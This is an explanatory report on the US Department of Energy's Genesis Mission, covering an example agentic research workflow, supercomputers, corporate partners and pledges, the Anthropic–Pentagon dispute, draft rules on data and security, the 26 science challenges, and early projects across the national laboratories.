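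3. **Running simulations.** AmSC looks for a suitable machine with free time and picks Perlmutter, at Berkeley. It copies the data there and starts 2,000 simulations, each of which calculates how fast lithium moves through a slightly different material.
4. **Training the surrogate.** The agent trains a neural network on 1,800 of the results and tests it on the other 200. The network then estimates the speed for half a million materials in a few minutes. The agent then checks the best 20 with full simulations.
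5. **Proposing an experiment.** Six candidates still look good. The agent suggests making three of them, including one where the surrogate was very uncertain, because that measurement would teach it the most. The chemist rejects one that would react with water and approves the other two.
6. **Keeping the results.** After the experiment, AmSC adds the measurements to the catalogue, with limits on who may see them. The next request can start from there.

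Steps 2 to 4 save the chemist the most time, but mistakes can accumulate. If each of five automated steps were right 95% of the time, and their errors were independent, the whole sequence would be right only about 77% of the time. An undetected unit error in step 2 could make the results of every later step wrong.

In March 2026, ModCon reported a smaller version of such a loop from the particle accelerator team. A language model retrieved relevant documents, made a plan and called a simulation tool, and people supervised each repetition.

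### The supercomputers

The platform uses three large machines that DOE already had and adds new ones with private partners. In the table, an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, measured on the high-precision test used to rank the world's fastest supercomputers. GPUs are the chips that do most of the computing in AI.

| Computer | Laboratory | Main partners | Size | Status in late 2026 |
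|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | 1.35 exaflops | Running |
| Aurora | Argonne | Intel, HPE | 1.01 exaflops | Running |
| Perlmutter | Berkeley | HPE, Nvidia | 0.08 exaflops | Running |
| Lux | Oak Ridge | AMD | Over 4,000 GPUs, 0.22 exaflops | Opened in November |
| Equinox | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | 10,000 GPUs planned | First due by mid-2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | Oracle, Nvidia | 100,000 GPUs planned | Planned |
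| Doudna | Berkeley | Dell, Nvidia | Over ten times Perlmutter's scientific output planned | First due in late 2026 |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | HPE, AMD | – | Due in 2028 |

In *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer*, Amir (2026) called Lux the first Genesis Mission supercomputer to go live. The article appeared on 20 November, which suggests Equinox had missed its scheduled date.

Lux was also late. DOE announced it in October 2025 and expected it in early 2026, according to TechInformed's *US Department of Energy and AMD to deploy two AI supercomputers*. The first announcement also included Oracle in the project, but Lockwood noticed that references to the company disappeared around early 2026. Despite the delay, Lux opened only about 13 months after it was announced. Discovery, which DOE announced on the same day and is buying in the traditional way, will not open to users until 2029,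 according to Electronics360.

The speed of an AI computer depends heavily on what it is calculating. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility lists Lux's theoretical peak as 0.32 exaflops for simulation, but 20 exaflops for training AI and 40 for inference, all on the same hardware. Simulations usually need numbers with about 16 digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Neural networks can use much less precise numbers, and the chips can process far more of these at once. Lux came 14th in the November 2026 ranking of supercomputers, which measures speed at high-precision arithmetic and so understates Lux's value for AI.

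DOE got Lux quickly, with AMD paying part of the cost, but the mission gets only half of the machine's time. The rest goes to paying customers, including AMD, which will use it for development and testing. The mission's half is 1.75 million node-hours a year, with eight GPUs per node. That is enough to keep about 1,600 GPUs busy all year, shared among all the Genesis projects that use Lux.

In February 2026, before Lux opened, Gil said at Brookhaven that the laboratories did not have enough computing power for the mission. Zhang reported him saying that the gap between what they and universities could use and what DOE had "is massive". That gap may somewhat overstate the need, since scientists tend to want more computer time when it is free. But the mission also adds to demand, because its promising models are supposed to grow and large groups of agents would need the same machines as simulations.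 Gil said DOE would have to "work with all the sectors" to add capacity. At its planned size, Solstice would have about 25 times as many GPUs as Lux.

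## The companies involved and the rules on access, data and security

DOE wants private partners partly because its laboratories are short of computing power and partly because companies own the best general-purpose AI models. On 18 December 2025, it announced agreements with 24 organisations. The table lists them by main business, with names from the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025).

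| Main business | Signatories |
|---|---|
| AI models | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Chips | AMD, Cerebras, Groq, Intel, Nvidia |
| Computers and cloud services | Amazon Web Services, Armada, CoreWeave, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Microsoft, Oracle |
| AI for research and engineering | Periodic Labs, Project Prometheus, Radical AI |
| Software and consulting | Accenture, Palantir |
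| Prize competitions | DrivenData, XPRIZE |

Each company signed a memorandum of understanding, which records what the two parties hope to do together but does not usually oblige the company to supply anything or the government to buy anything. Some of the companies already had projects with the laboratories, while others had only answered a request for information, in which DOE asks companies what they could offer.

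In a tentative announcement, Anthropic wrote that it "seeks to provide" researchers with its Claude models and a team of engineers, who could build agents and connect Claude to scientific instruments. It left the details to "potential future arrangements". CSIS also noted that nobody had yet defined the companies' precise role. DOE did set one condition, that anything the partners make for the mission must be "architecture-agnostic", meaning it should not depend on one manufacturer's chips.

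### What the companies have promised since

The first large pledges came at a summit on 22 July 2026. The Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $800 million in support from partners, including computing, access to AI models, expert help and some direct funding. Google Cloud (2026) offered $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens, the units companies use to charge for language models. Google DeepMind had already given all 17 laboratories early access to its scientific tools. IBM promised up to $50 million of time on its quantum computers over five years, according to GovConWire.

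OpenAI's offer was smaller, at $7 million. Dawan Africa (2026) reported that $4 million of it would give about 2,000 researchers access to Codex, the company's coding agent. The rest would pay for two large research projects to use OpenAI's models.

The sums grew considerably in October, when eleven partners pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google promised $150 million each, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix, 2026, *英伟达、AMD、OpenAI等巨头承诺24亿美元*). The other six partners therefore pledged about $400 million between them.

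The October total probably includes some of the July pledges. The Department of Energy's fact sheet for the mission's anniversary in November gave a total of $2.5 billion in tools and computing, which is less than the July and October figures combined.

These sums are hard to compare with a research budget. Nvidia's contribution averages $200 million a year because it is spread over five years (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia commits $1 billion to US science over five years*). Credits also buy only the donor's own products, so they can pay for a chemist's simulations but not the chemist's salary. A company that values its credits at list price spends less than the announced amount. According to Phoenix, cloud companies are already short of computing capacity and charge high prices for it, and it is unclear how they will reserve the promised share for scientists.

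### Anthropic's dispute with the government

In February 2026, two months after Anthropic signed, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted military use of Claude. Anthropic refused because it feared the military might use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. President Trump then told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, according to PBS News. On 5 March the Pentagon formally declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Fortune (2026) said could force other government contractors to drop Claude.

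DOE responded to Trump's order by reviewing all its contracts and uses of Anthropic's technology, Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*. Lawrence Livermore was using Claude, and the NNSA had worked with Anthropic on a classifier, a program that tries to tell harmless questions about nuclear technology from dangerous ones.

Courts have since reached different conclusions on different parts of the dispute. In August a federal judge in California called the government's actions "illegal and baseless", according to Alder's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The commentary site Popular AI explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) that the ruling also covered the order for agencies to cut ties with Anthropic, but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

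On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude so that it would not perform military tasks. The ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its systems and out of work done for it (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

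DOE is a separate department, so the September ruling does not by itself exclude Claude from the Genesis Mission. Anthropic made its $150 million pledge less than two weeks after the ruling. But the national laboratories also do research for the Pentagon, and teams on those projects would presumably have to use another company's model.

### The Genesis Mission Consortium

Each of the 24 agreements was between DOE and a single organisation. On 9 February 2026, DOE launched the Genesis Mission Consortium to give these organisations and later partners a common point of contact. The consortium is administered by TechWerx, a "partnership intermediary", which is an outside body that helps DOE work with companies and universities. RTI International, a non-profit research institute in North Carolina, operates TechWerx.

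Members get introductions to possible partners, help forming teams for DOE's funding competitions, and invitations to workshops and an annual meeting. They can also join working groups on AI models, data standards, computing, and robotics, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Consortium to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2026). The announcement does not list money or an account on the Genesis Mission Platform among the benefits.

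The consortium may be most valuable for introducing potential partners to each other. DOE required large teams applying for the mission's main grants in 2026 to include a private partner, and encouraged small teams to find one. A university group with a good dataset but no industry contacts could use the consortium to look for a company, and a company could use it to find a laboratory with the right instrument.

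By July the consortium had 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropic organisations, along with all 17 national laboratories and five NNSA plants and sites. DOE was only then extending it to universities, although the February announcement had described academic institutions as part of it and the mission's director had called universities "a pillar" before Congress.

### Rules that exist and rules still in draft

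The executive order requires DOE to write rules on access, security and ownership, but sets no deadline for most of them. The table shows what the order requires and where the work stood in 2026. DOE's slides from March are the latest detailed account of the drafting, so DOE may have finished some of the rules since then.

| Subject | Requirement in the order | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Participating agencies must use the platform for work on the challenges | Open to approved teams with Phase I awards |
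| Vetting | "Highest standards" for users and collaborators | Expert group drafting a plan in March |
| Restricted data | Respect for classification, privacy and intellectual property | Separate NNSA teams; secure areas in AmSC's design |
| Inventions and models | Clear policies on ownership, licences and trade secrets | ModCon team drafting standard wording in March |
| Cybersecurity | Federal standards, and uniform rules for outside partners | Same expert group drafting a plan in March |
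| Export control | Compliance by outside partners | Existing law applies |

When the order came out, Sokhansanj and Arnold pointed out that it did not settle who could use the platform, how DOE would vet users, or whether the platform would serve science broadly or mainly national security. DOE has partly answered the last question, since its early users work on subjects from fusion to biology. The agencies that joined in July will bring in researchers whom DOE has never had to vet.

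To vet users, DOE must confirm their identity and decide what each one may do, because someone who may safely read a catalogue of crystal structures should not necessarily be able to download a model trained on a company's reactor designs. The user facilities handle tens of thousands of visitors a year, so a slow check on each one would remove some of the convenience of a common login.

**Open, proprietary and classified data.** AmSC's design includes "secure enclaves", walled-off computing areas where an approved program can work on restricted files without releasing them to other users. In principle, a company could let a laboratory train a model on the company's data in an enclave and take out only the finished model.

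Classified work needs separate computers and networks, which the weapons laboratories already have. The Department of Energy says the NNSA is funding the security-related challenges through a separate process. Keeping classified and unclassified material apart will take work. One of the 26 challenges involves digitising eight decades of nuclear records, some classified and some not, and someone has to decide whether each document belongs with the classified material before an AI system can search it.

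Existing law settles some questions about who owns inventions. Under the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities, non-profits and small businesses can usually keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money, while the government gets a free licence to use them. When a company and a laboratory share the work under a cooperative research and development agreement, they negotiate ownership in advance and can keep the resulting data confidential for up to five years.

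The order calls for a policy on "innovations arising from AI-directed experiments". A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that only a human can be an inventor under US patent law. If an AI agent chose a new alloy and a robot made it, the laboratory would have to show that a person had conceived the invention, or nobody could patent it.

Patent law suits trained models badly, because a model's value lies in billions of numbers set by training on the data. If a company adapts its own model using measurements from an X-ray source, the contract has to specify whether the laboratory can keep a copy, whether other researchers can use it, and whether the company can sell it. The contract should also cover what the company learns from the work. Anthropic, for example, expects to use lessons from its work with DOE to improve the AI tools that researchers use. That could benefit both sides, but the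 order requires only that partnerships "maximize public benefit", and the public's share depends on terms that ModCon's team was still drafting in March.

The order requires the platform to meet federal cybersecurity and supply chain standards but doesn't specify which ones. It only encourages other agencies to take security measures suited to the risk. It also instructs the Secretary to review which technical and operational standards are needed for laboratories where AI directs the experiments. In 2026, DOE invited research proposals on cybersecurity for AI-driven science.

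Export controls restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to other countries, but showing controlled technical data to a foreign scientist at an American laboratory may also legally count as an export. A shared platform could accidentally make such an export if an AI agent retrieved a controlled document for the wrong user. The mission is also becoming more international. The order directs the science adviser to look for foreign collaborations, and GovConWire reported that Japan joined in June 2026 through a $1 billion partnership.

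### Dependence on suppliers

Wilkinson wrote that DOE has "leaned heavily" on private partners. Nvidia accounts for over 40% of the total pledged in October, and the top five companies account for more than 80%. Gil considers such partners necessary because the laboratories don't have enough computing.

The risk varies with the kind of work. DOE has its own supercomputers for simulations, so research would slow but not stop if a company withdrew its credits. The laboratories can also run open models such as Meta's Llama on those machines. But they cannot run the leading commercial models without the companies' consent, and if one became unavailable, they would have to change their software and repeat their tests. The dispute with Anthropic showed that a model can become unavailable within days, and that the government can be the cause.

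DOE's main protections against dependence on one vendor are its insistence on products that work with any manufacturer's chips and ModCon's preference for agents that are not tied to a single vendor. Free credits encourage the opposite, because a team with a large Nvidia grant has a strong reason to write its software for Nvidia's chips. Moving that software to AMD's machines later can take months.

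### Leakage of nuclear and biological knowledge

CSIS warned that foundation models trained on sensitive federal data could leak "dual-use" insights, or knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses. Controls on files do not fully prevent this, because a model can reproduce passages from its training data or combine several harmless facts into an answer that would be classified if a person wrote it. CSIS thought the order acknowledged the tension between security and openness but offered no framework for managing it, and added that American research has never handled this trade-off well.

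Sokhansanj and Arnold are particularly worried about biology. They argue that AI and automated laboratories can make it easier to alter dangerous pathogens, and that the mission began before the government had finished updating its safety rules. An executive order of May 2025 called for a new policy on high-risk biological research and a revised system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. By December, some agencies had stopped funding "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful or contagious, but several other updates were unfinished.

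Federal rules clearly govern government-funded research, but even finished rules would leave a gap. Sokhansanj and Arnold ask what would happen if a private company took a federal model or dataset and did the laboratory work itself, with its own money. DOE could write limits into its model's licence, but it would struggle to detect a breach.

DOE's measures so far deal with only parts of the problem. Keeping NNSA work separate protects the most sensitive nuclear data but also withholds it from models for open science. The nuclear classifier can flag suspicious chatbot conversations but would not help if somebody copied a model and ran it elsewhere. ModCon's safety group tests models by attacking them, which might reveal a leak before release. Vetting is especially important for biology because much of the relevant data is unclassified and the NNSA's separate networks don't protect it.

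## The 26 challenges published in February 2026

The challenges are problems that DOE wants researchers to solve with the shared platform. The executive order called for at least 20, in fields that Zhang lists as advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear fission and fusion, quantum information science, and microelectronics. DOE published 26 on 12 February 2026. Eight of them closely match those fields, and the others range from the electricity grid to dark matter and nuclear weapons.

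According to that day's press release, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), DOE chose each challenge for its potential to bring Americans "measurable benefits" and to use the mission's AI, facilities and partnerships. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* gives a full description of each challenge, about a page long, but does not group them. The table below shortens their names and groups them by DOE's three missions, although a few could go elsewhere, such as microelectronics, which matters to all three.

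| Mission | Challenge | Proposed use of AI | Target or date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Power grid | Plan, run and protect the grid | Decisions 20–100 times faster; cost and reliability at least 10% better |
| Energy | Nuclear energy | Design, license, build and run reactors | Schedules at least twice as fast; operating costs down by more than 50% |
| Energy | Nuclear cleanup | Predict how waste treatment works at full scale | 2040 |
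| Energy | Fusion | Model a whole fusion plant | – |
| Energy | Critical minerals | Find and refine ores, design substitutes | – |
| Energy | Subsurface energy | Predict the behaviour of oil, gas and heat in fractured rock | – |
| Energy | Water | Forecast supplies weeks to years ahead | – |
| Energy | Data centres | Test new designs and their effects on the grid | – |
| Energy | Buildings | Speed up design and permits, improve controls | – |
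| Energy | Manufacturing | Turn discoveries into industrial processes | – |
| Energy | Biotechnology | Design biological processes and scale them up | Production faster by "orders of magnitude" |
| Discovery science | Autonomous laboratories | Choose, run and analyse experiments | – |
| Discovery science | Materials | Design a material from the properties it needs | Time to market cut from years or decades to "months to a few years" |
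| Discovery science | Particle accelerators | Tune and run the machines | – |
| Discovery science | Unified physics | Learn from collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys together | Analysis faster by "orders of magnitude" |
| Discovery science | Quantum algorithms | Invent programs for quantum computers | – |
| Discovery science | Quantum systems | Control fragile devices and correct their errors | – |
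| Discovery science | Microelectronics | Design materials, chips and factories together | – |
| National security | Weapons materials | Develop, test and certify materials | Plutonium purification methods in days instead of months |
| National security | Weapons design and production | Connect designers with factories | – |
| National security | Nuclear experiments | Plan and steer tests at scarce facilities | – |
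| National security | Historic nuclear data | Digitise eight decades of records | Cataloguing effort cut about tenfold |
| National security | Nuclear safety rules | Draft safety analyses and work plans | Planning and paperwork time cut by over 50% |
| National security | Nuclear emergencies | Combine sensor data with intelligence | Response in hours instead of days |
| National security | Proliferation | Find signs of weapons work in satellite images and other data | – |
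| National security | Nuclear forensics | Trace nuclear material to its source | – |

Sixteen of the 26 entries have neither a numerical target nor a date. Two of the other ten have only "orders of magnitude" as a target, which could mean a hundredfold or a millionfold. The cleanup entry is the only one with a date.

### The form of an entry

Every entry has the same four parts. "Challenge" describes the problem, "AI solution" describes the methods DOE has in mind, "justification" explains why DOE should do the work, and "national impact" describes the expected benefits.

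The fusion challenge is that a power plant needs progress in six connected areas at once. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) lists them as structural materials, plasma-facing parts, plasma confinement, the fuel cycle, the "blanket" (which surrounds the plasma, captures heat and breeds fuel), and whole-plant engineering. DOE's AI solution is a "Digital Convergence Platform" of linked simulations, surrogate models and digital twins, which would let a designer see how a change in one area affects the other five. DOE justifies this by citing its existing fusion experiments, supercomputers and industrial partners. It lists the national impact as earlier fusion power, but doesn't say how much earlier.

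The format does not include a deadline, a budget or evidence that enough data exist. Seven of the eight national security entries have an extra paragraph on what the NNSA must build first, such as rules for sharing data across classified and unclassified systems, or steps where a person has to approve what the AI proposes. They therefore disclose more about the groundwork than most of the civilian entries.

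### The power grid

Before a large data centre or power station can connect to the grid, engineers have to check that it will not overload lines elsewhere. They simulate the network under many conditions, including the sudden failure of a line, and the process can take years. DOE wants to speed up these studies, as well as work on long-term planning, daily operations and security.

DOE proposes two methods. *Deep learning* trains large neural networks on data, in this case newly combined records from many parts of the grid. In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions work best, presumably in a simulated grid where mistakes are harmless. DOE justifies the work on the grounds that utilities have the data but avoid risk, focus on their own regions and have limited ability to develop new technology. DOE can test new tools at sites in Idaho and Colorado before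 utilities rely on them.

DOE aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and to achieve "at least 10% improvement in electricity cost and reliability". In the press release, however, the figure is "up to 10 percent", a maximum rather than a minimum.

DOE gives no baseline for either version and does not define reliability. One common measure is how long customers go without power. The average American customer loses power for about two hours a year outside major storms, so a 10% improvement would cut that by about 12 minutes. The cost target is harder to reach through faster decisions alone, because utilities would still have to pay for fuel, power lines and transformers.

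### Nuclear energy

DOE wants to use AI at every stage of a reactor's life, from design and licensing to construction and operation, with people supervising the work. It lists surrogate models, agents, autonomous laboratories and digital twins as methods. The only example it develops is a digital twin that interprets a running reactor's data in real time, which could help operators notice a failing pump early.

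The nuclear targets are among the clearest in the document. They call for schedules at least twice as fast and operating costs cut by more than half. The schedule target will be difficult to meet because construction takes so much of the time. At Plant Vogtle in Georgia, the most recent large nuclear project in the United States, building two reactors took about 11 years. AI may shorten the calculations and the paperwork, but doubling the overall pace would also require faster work on site. DOE also doesn't control the whole schedule, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses commercial reactors.

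DOE also expects to save several billion dollars per gigawatt of capacity. This is plausible over a plant's lifetime. A one-gigawatt plant typically costs roughly $200 million a year to run, so halving that would save $4 billion over 40 years. But most of the cost of electricity from a new plant comes from building and financing it, and the entry has no target for construction costs.

### Nuclear cleanup

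DOE estimates its liability for cleaning up nuclear sites at $540 billion over eight decades. The work includes treating about 90 million gallons of highly radioactive waste in tanks, much of it left over from making plutonium for weapons. The usual treatment is to mix the waste with glass-forming materials, melt the mixture and seal the glass in steel containers.

A process that works in a beaker may fail in a factory, where solids can settle in a pipe or a melter can heat unevenly. DOE wants a foundation model that predicts how a process will change as it moves from the laboratory to a pilot plant and then to full scale. The model would learn from more than 30 years of operating data, including records from two treatment plants at Savannah River in South Carolina. Laboratory experts would run simulations on Equinox, the planned supercomputer at Argonne.

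DOE hopes the model will also help at Hanford in Washington State, whose treatment plant made its first glass from tank waste only in October 2025. This is the most uncertain part of the plan because Hanford's waste has a different and more varied chemistry, so the model would have to make predictions about mixtures unlike those it trained on.

The $540 billion is the size of the cleanup liability, and DOE has no figure for how much of it AI should save. It says only that the model should help to meet the cleanup office's existing "2040 vision" with "significant liability reduction". Saving even one per cent of the liability would be worth $5.4 billion, about as much as all the federal commitments to the mission that the White House announced in July 2026.

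### Autonomous laboratories

DOE says that AI-driven laboratories are "critical to achieving the Genesis Mission goals", but their entry in the list has no numerical target or date. According to the entry, people plan, run and interpret experiments one step at a time, while the number of possible experiments is enormous. An alloy of five metals, for instance, has thousands of possible recipes even before anyone varies the temperature.

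DOE's solution is to use AI in the experiment itself. Software on computers near the instrument ("edge AI") would analyse the results immediately and use them to choose the next sample. AI would also suggest hypotheses and organise the data for sharing. DOE speaks only of automating "at least some parts" of an experiment. Besides speed, it expects more data for training models and experiments that are easier to repeat.

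Either benefit would be easy to measure. DOE could set a target for samples tested per week, the cost of each sample, or the share of results that a second laboratory reproduces. The last target would be especially useful because a robot can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times before anyone notices.

### Gil's test for a suitable problem

A problem passes Gil's test of "good data scaling laws" if a model for it keeps improving as the model and its training data grow. A team can check this by training the same kind of model on larger and larger portions of its data. The numbers in this example are invented.

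| Training examples | Error of model A | Error of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 32% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 28% |
| 100,000 | 8% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 (predicted) | 4% | 25% |

Model A's error halves each time the data grow tenfold. With the same increases, Model B's error falls by 4 percentage points, then 2, then 1, so it will never fall below 24%. In the scaling-law formula given earlier, both models have the same exponent b, about 0.3, but the floor c is zero for A and 24% for B.

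Under Gil's test, model A's team should get more data and computing, which model B's team would mostly waste. Model B's data may leave out something that affects the result, such as the temperature of each sample. If so, its team needs better measurements first.

Even if a model passes the test, the extra data may be unaffordable. If each example cost $100 to measure, the 900,000 new ones that model A needs would cost $90 million. Training data for surrogate models are often cheaper because they come from simulations rather than experiments. The prediction could also be wrong, since a trend that holds for three measurements may flatten at the fourth.

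DOE does not report a scaling law for any of the 26 challenges or cite one as a reason for choosing them. The test therefore seems to be for deciding which projects to expand, not which challenges to include.

Gil said that some problems lack suitable data, but Zhang's report does not mention any by name. Several of DOE's own entries describe shortages, though:

- **Historic nuclear data.** Many of the records exist only as notes, printed pages or photographs, so models cannot use them until someone digitises and labels them.
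- **Subsurface energy.** Nobody can observe a deep reservoir directly, and models have to infer its structure from indirect evidence such as seismic waves.
- **Biotechnology.** AI would have to learn from "sparse, noisy data" about very complex systems.
- **Quantum systems.** Observing a quantum device can be "costly and destructive", which limits how much data an experiment can produce.
- **Nuclear forensics.** DOE still needs to build libraries of samples whose origins are known.

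The first of these shortages is the easiest to fix because the information already exists. Subsurface energy is closer to model B. More seismic surveys would help, but they might never reveal every small fracture that controls where oil or water flows.

Some data exist but are hard to share. In *Data Challenges Facing the Genesis Mission*, written for the data-transfer service Globus, Foster (2026) agreed with an earlier article that AI for science needs infrastructure for sharing and trusting data as well as capable models. Gil seems to accept this. Asked on a podcast in April what success would look like, he pointed to AlphaFold and the Protein Data Bank, according to the Potomac Officers Club. The National Science Foundation has since promised $100 million for datasets that would work like the Protein Data Bank, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis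 Mission* (2026).

### The case for fewer challenges

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an innovation policy think tank in Washington, supports the mission but argued in mid-2026 that it has too many goals. The executive order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project, but IFP pointed out that the earlier project had one goal, not 26. It recommended choosing "a handful of outcomes" that DOE could explain to Congress and the public.

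IFP argues that each priority needs enough money and attention to succeed. It cites research organisations that estimate that bringing AI into one new field costs hundreds of millions of dollars. DOE's first call for proposals offered $294 million in total, or about $11 million per challenge if divided equally. AI also polls poorly with the American public, and IFP fears that a broad programme with few successes would weaken support for later work.

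IFP would judge each challenge by whether it has a measurable outcome and whether the government has something special to offer. It praises the nuclear energy targets and wants similar ones for other challenges, such as how much DOE intends to cut electricity prices or cleanup costs. It thinks the government is strongest in basic science, classified research and problems that need national coordination, such as the grid. Companies already lead in general AI tools for science, and start-ups are investing heavily in autonomous laboratories, so IFP wants DOE to be selective in those areas.

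IFP also wants DOE to decide whether the challenges or the platform comes first. Building a cleanup model requires Savannah River's data and experts, while building a platform for all scientists requires compatible systems at every laboratory. DOE could do both, but IFP calls that "a big lift" without more money. The priorities were also inconsistent, since the call for proposals listed 21 areas that only partly matched the 26 challenges.

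IFP admits that a shorter list would be unpopular. Most of the challenges grew out of existing projects at particular laboratories, and members of Congress may not want to fund a mission that leaves out their state. IFP suggests continuing current grants and letting every laboratory compete for the chosen topics.

DOE does not seem to have answered IFP directly. One answer is that the executive order required at least 20 challenges, so DOE could not have published a list of five, though it could have ranked the challenges. Gil's remarks at Brookhaven suggest another answer, that DOE can start many projects and expand the ones whose models scale well instead of guessing in advance where AI will work.

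The two approaches could lead to different choices, because Gil's test favours fields that already have a lot of data, like particle physics, even if the public benefit is distant, while IFP's criteria favour goals like cheaper nuclear power, even if nobody has yet shown that a model for them improves with more data. DOE could sensibly compromise by using the scaling test within each challenge and public benefit to choose between challenges, but it would still need to give the other 16 entries targets.

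### The expanded list

The list grew to 33 challenges on 22 July 2026, when other agencies joined. The new version, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, has about ten new entries. Four concern health: chronic disease, drug discovery, childhood cancer and care for veterans. Others cover predicting living systems, biological threats, weapon components and software security. NASA has two, one on designing and running spacecraft and one on searching more than 150 petabytes of data from its missions.

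The veterans' challenge builds on work that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and DOE have done together since 2016. Copies of VA health records and genetic data are already in a secure system at Oak Ridge, where researchers have trained models on 1.7 trillion tokens of clinical text. Data on childhood cancer are scarcer, because it consists of hundreds of rare diseases with few patients each. DOE and the health department hope to train models across many hospitals without moving the patients' records to one place.

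DOE kept most of the original entries and widened some of them. The buildings challenge, for example, now includes roads, bridges and ports. The targets for the grid and nuclear energy did not change, nor did the 2040 date for cleanup. But DOE merged two of the weapons challenges and dropped the separate entries for historic nuclear data and nuclear safety rules, along with their numerical targets.

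Drug discovery is the clearest improvement. Its target is to halve, within ten years, the time needed to bring a new treatment to patients. Few other challenges have a numerical target or a deadline.

The list may grow again. The White House announced a natural resources challenge, led by the Department of the Interior, that is not among the 33. The Department of Agriculture also plans its own challenge, according to Science Societies.

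## The first joint projects across the 17 laboratories

Teams were already working on several of the challenges when the Department of Energy (DOE) published them. Berkeley Lab had announced two of these teams on 2 February 2026, ten days before the list came out. In March, DOE listed ten projects that had started and described "alignment and coordination" across all 17 laboratories. But while some laboratories ran large projects with partners in several states, a few had no project of their own that DOE had made public.

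### What each laboratory does

Argonne leads seven of the platform's 16 early science teams, Berkeley leads two, and seven other laboratories lead one each, according to ModCon. These teams are a good guide to who led the work. Information about the other eight laboratories' roles comes mostly from DOE's pages on the challenges and the laboratories' own announcements.

| Laboratory | Early teams led | Main role |
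|---|---|---|
| Argonne | 7 | Leads ModCon; teams on chips, critical minerals, combustion, quantum algorithms, cosmology and scientific software |
| Lawrence Berkeley | 2 | Particle accelerators (MOAT); X-ray and neutron images (SYNAPS-I) |
| Oak Ridge | 1 | Leads AmSC; quantum magnets (MAIQMag) |
| Idaho | 1 | Nuclear power plants (PROMETHEUS) |
| Princeton Plasma Physics | 1 | Fusion (Fusion-FM) |
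| Pacific Northwest | 1 | Biology, critical minerals, safety tests for AI models |
| Rockies | 1 | Power grid |
| SLAC | 1 | Catalysts, using X-ray and neutron data together (ISAAC) |
| Fermilab | 1 | Chip design; common formats for collider data |
| Brookhaven | 0 | Foundation model for nuclear and particle physics; platform prototype |
| Thomas Jefferson | 0 | Predicting accelerator faults; data services for AmSC |
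| National Energy Technology | 0 | Supplies a store of energy research data to AmSC |
| Ames | 0 | Magnets without rare-earth elements |
| Sandia | 0 | Fast models of materials; partner in PROMETHEUS |
| Los Alamos | 0 | Research agents (URSA) |
| Lawrence Livermore | 0 | General coordination in early 2026; later, proteins that bind rare-earth metals |
| Savannah River | 0 | General coordination |

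Savannah River doesn't lead a team or supply any of AmSC's infrastructure, although the cleanup challenge would rely on its operating records. Livermore's early role looks just as general, but the lab may also have worked on the NNSA's security projects, and DOE has published little about those.

Some of the contributions are older than the mission. Sandia's MALA software predicts the arrangement of electrons in a material. According to the Department of Energy (DOE), it ran more than 5,000 times faster than the standard method on a system of 2,000 atoms. It won an industry award in 2023, and DOE plans to offer it on the platform. Ames presents its search for new magnets as part of the mission in *Ames Lab scientist provides AI-driven roadmap for future permanent magnet design*. Putting existing tools on a shared platform is useful, but it means a laboratory's place in the table does not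 always reflect new work.

### MOAT: particle accelerators

The Multi-Office particle Accelerator Team (MOAT) builds AI tools for designing and running accelerators. Jean-Luc Vay of Berkeley Lab leads it, with partners at Argonne, Brookhaven, Fermilab, Thomas Jefferson, Oak Ridge and SLAC. Accelerators and light sources make up half of the Office of Science's user facilities, according to Berkeley Lab's *AI for Smarter, More Powerful, More Efficient Particle Accelerators* (2026). A tool that worked on all of them would therefore reach many of DOE's outside users.

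A large accelerator can have hundreds of thousands of variables, such as magnet currents and beam position readings. An operator investigating a drifting beam has to know which ones to look up. MOAT's main tool, an agent platform called Osprey, accepts requests in ordinary English. In a video that accompanies Berkeley Lab's *The Multi-Office Particle Accelerator Team*, an operator asks for "beam position correlations from sector 4 today". Osprey finds the relevant variables, retrieves the stored readings, then writes and runs a program to analyse them.

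MOAT started from an earlier agent, the Accelerator Assistant, which could also operate the machine. Thorsten Hellert of Berkeley and colleagues tested it at the laboratory's Advanced Light Source and described the results in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (2025). The assistant turned a written request into a multi-stage experiment on the electron storage ring. It made a full plan before acting and could use only a limited set of tools. Preparing the experiment took about a hundredth of the usual time, but that saving does not include the measurements, which may take as long as before.

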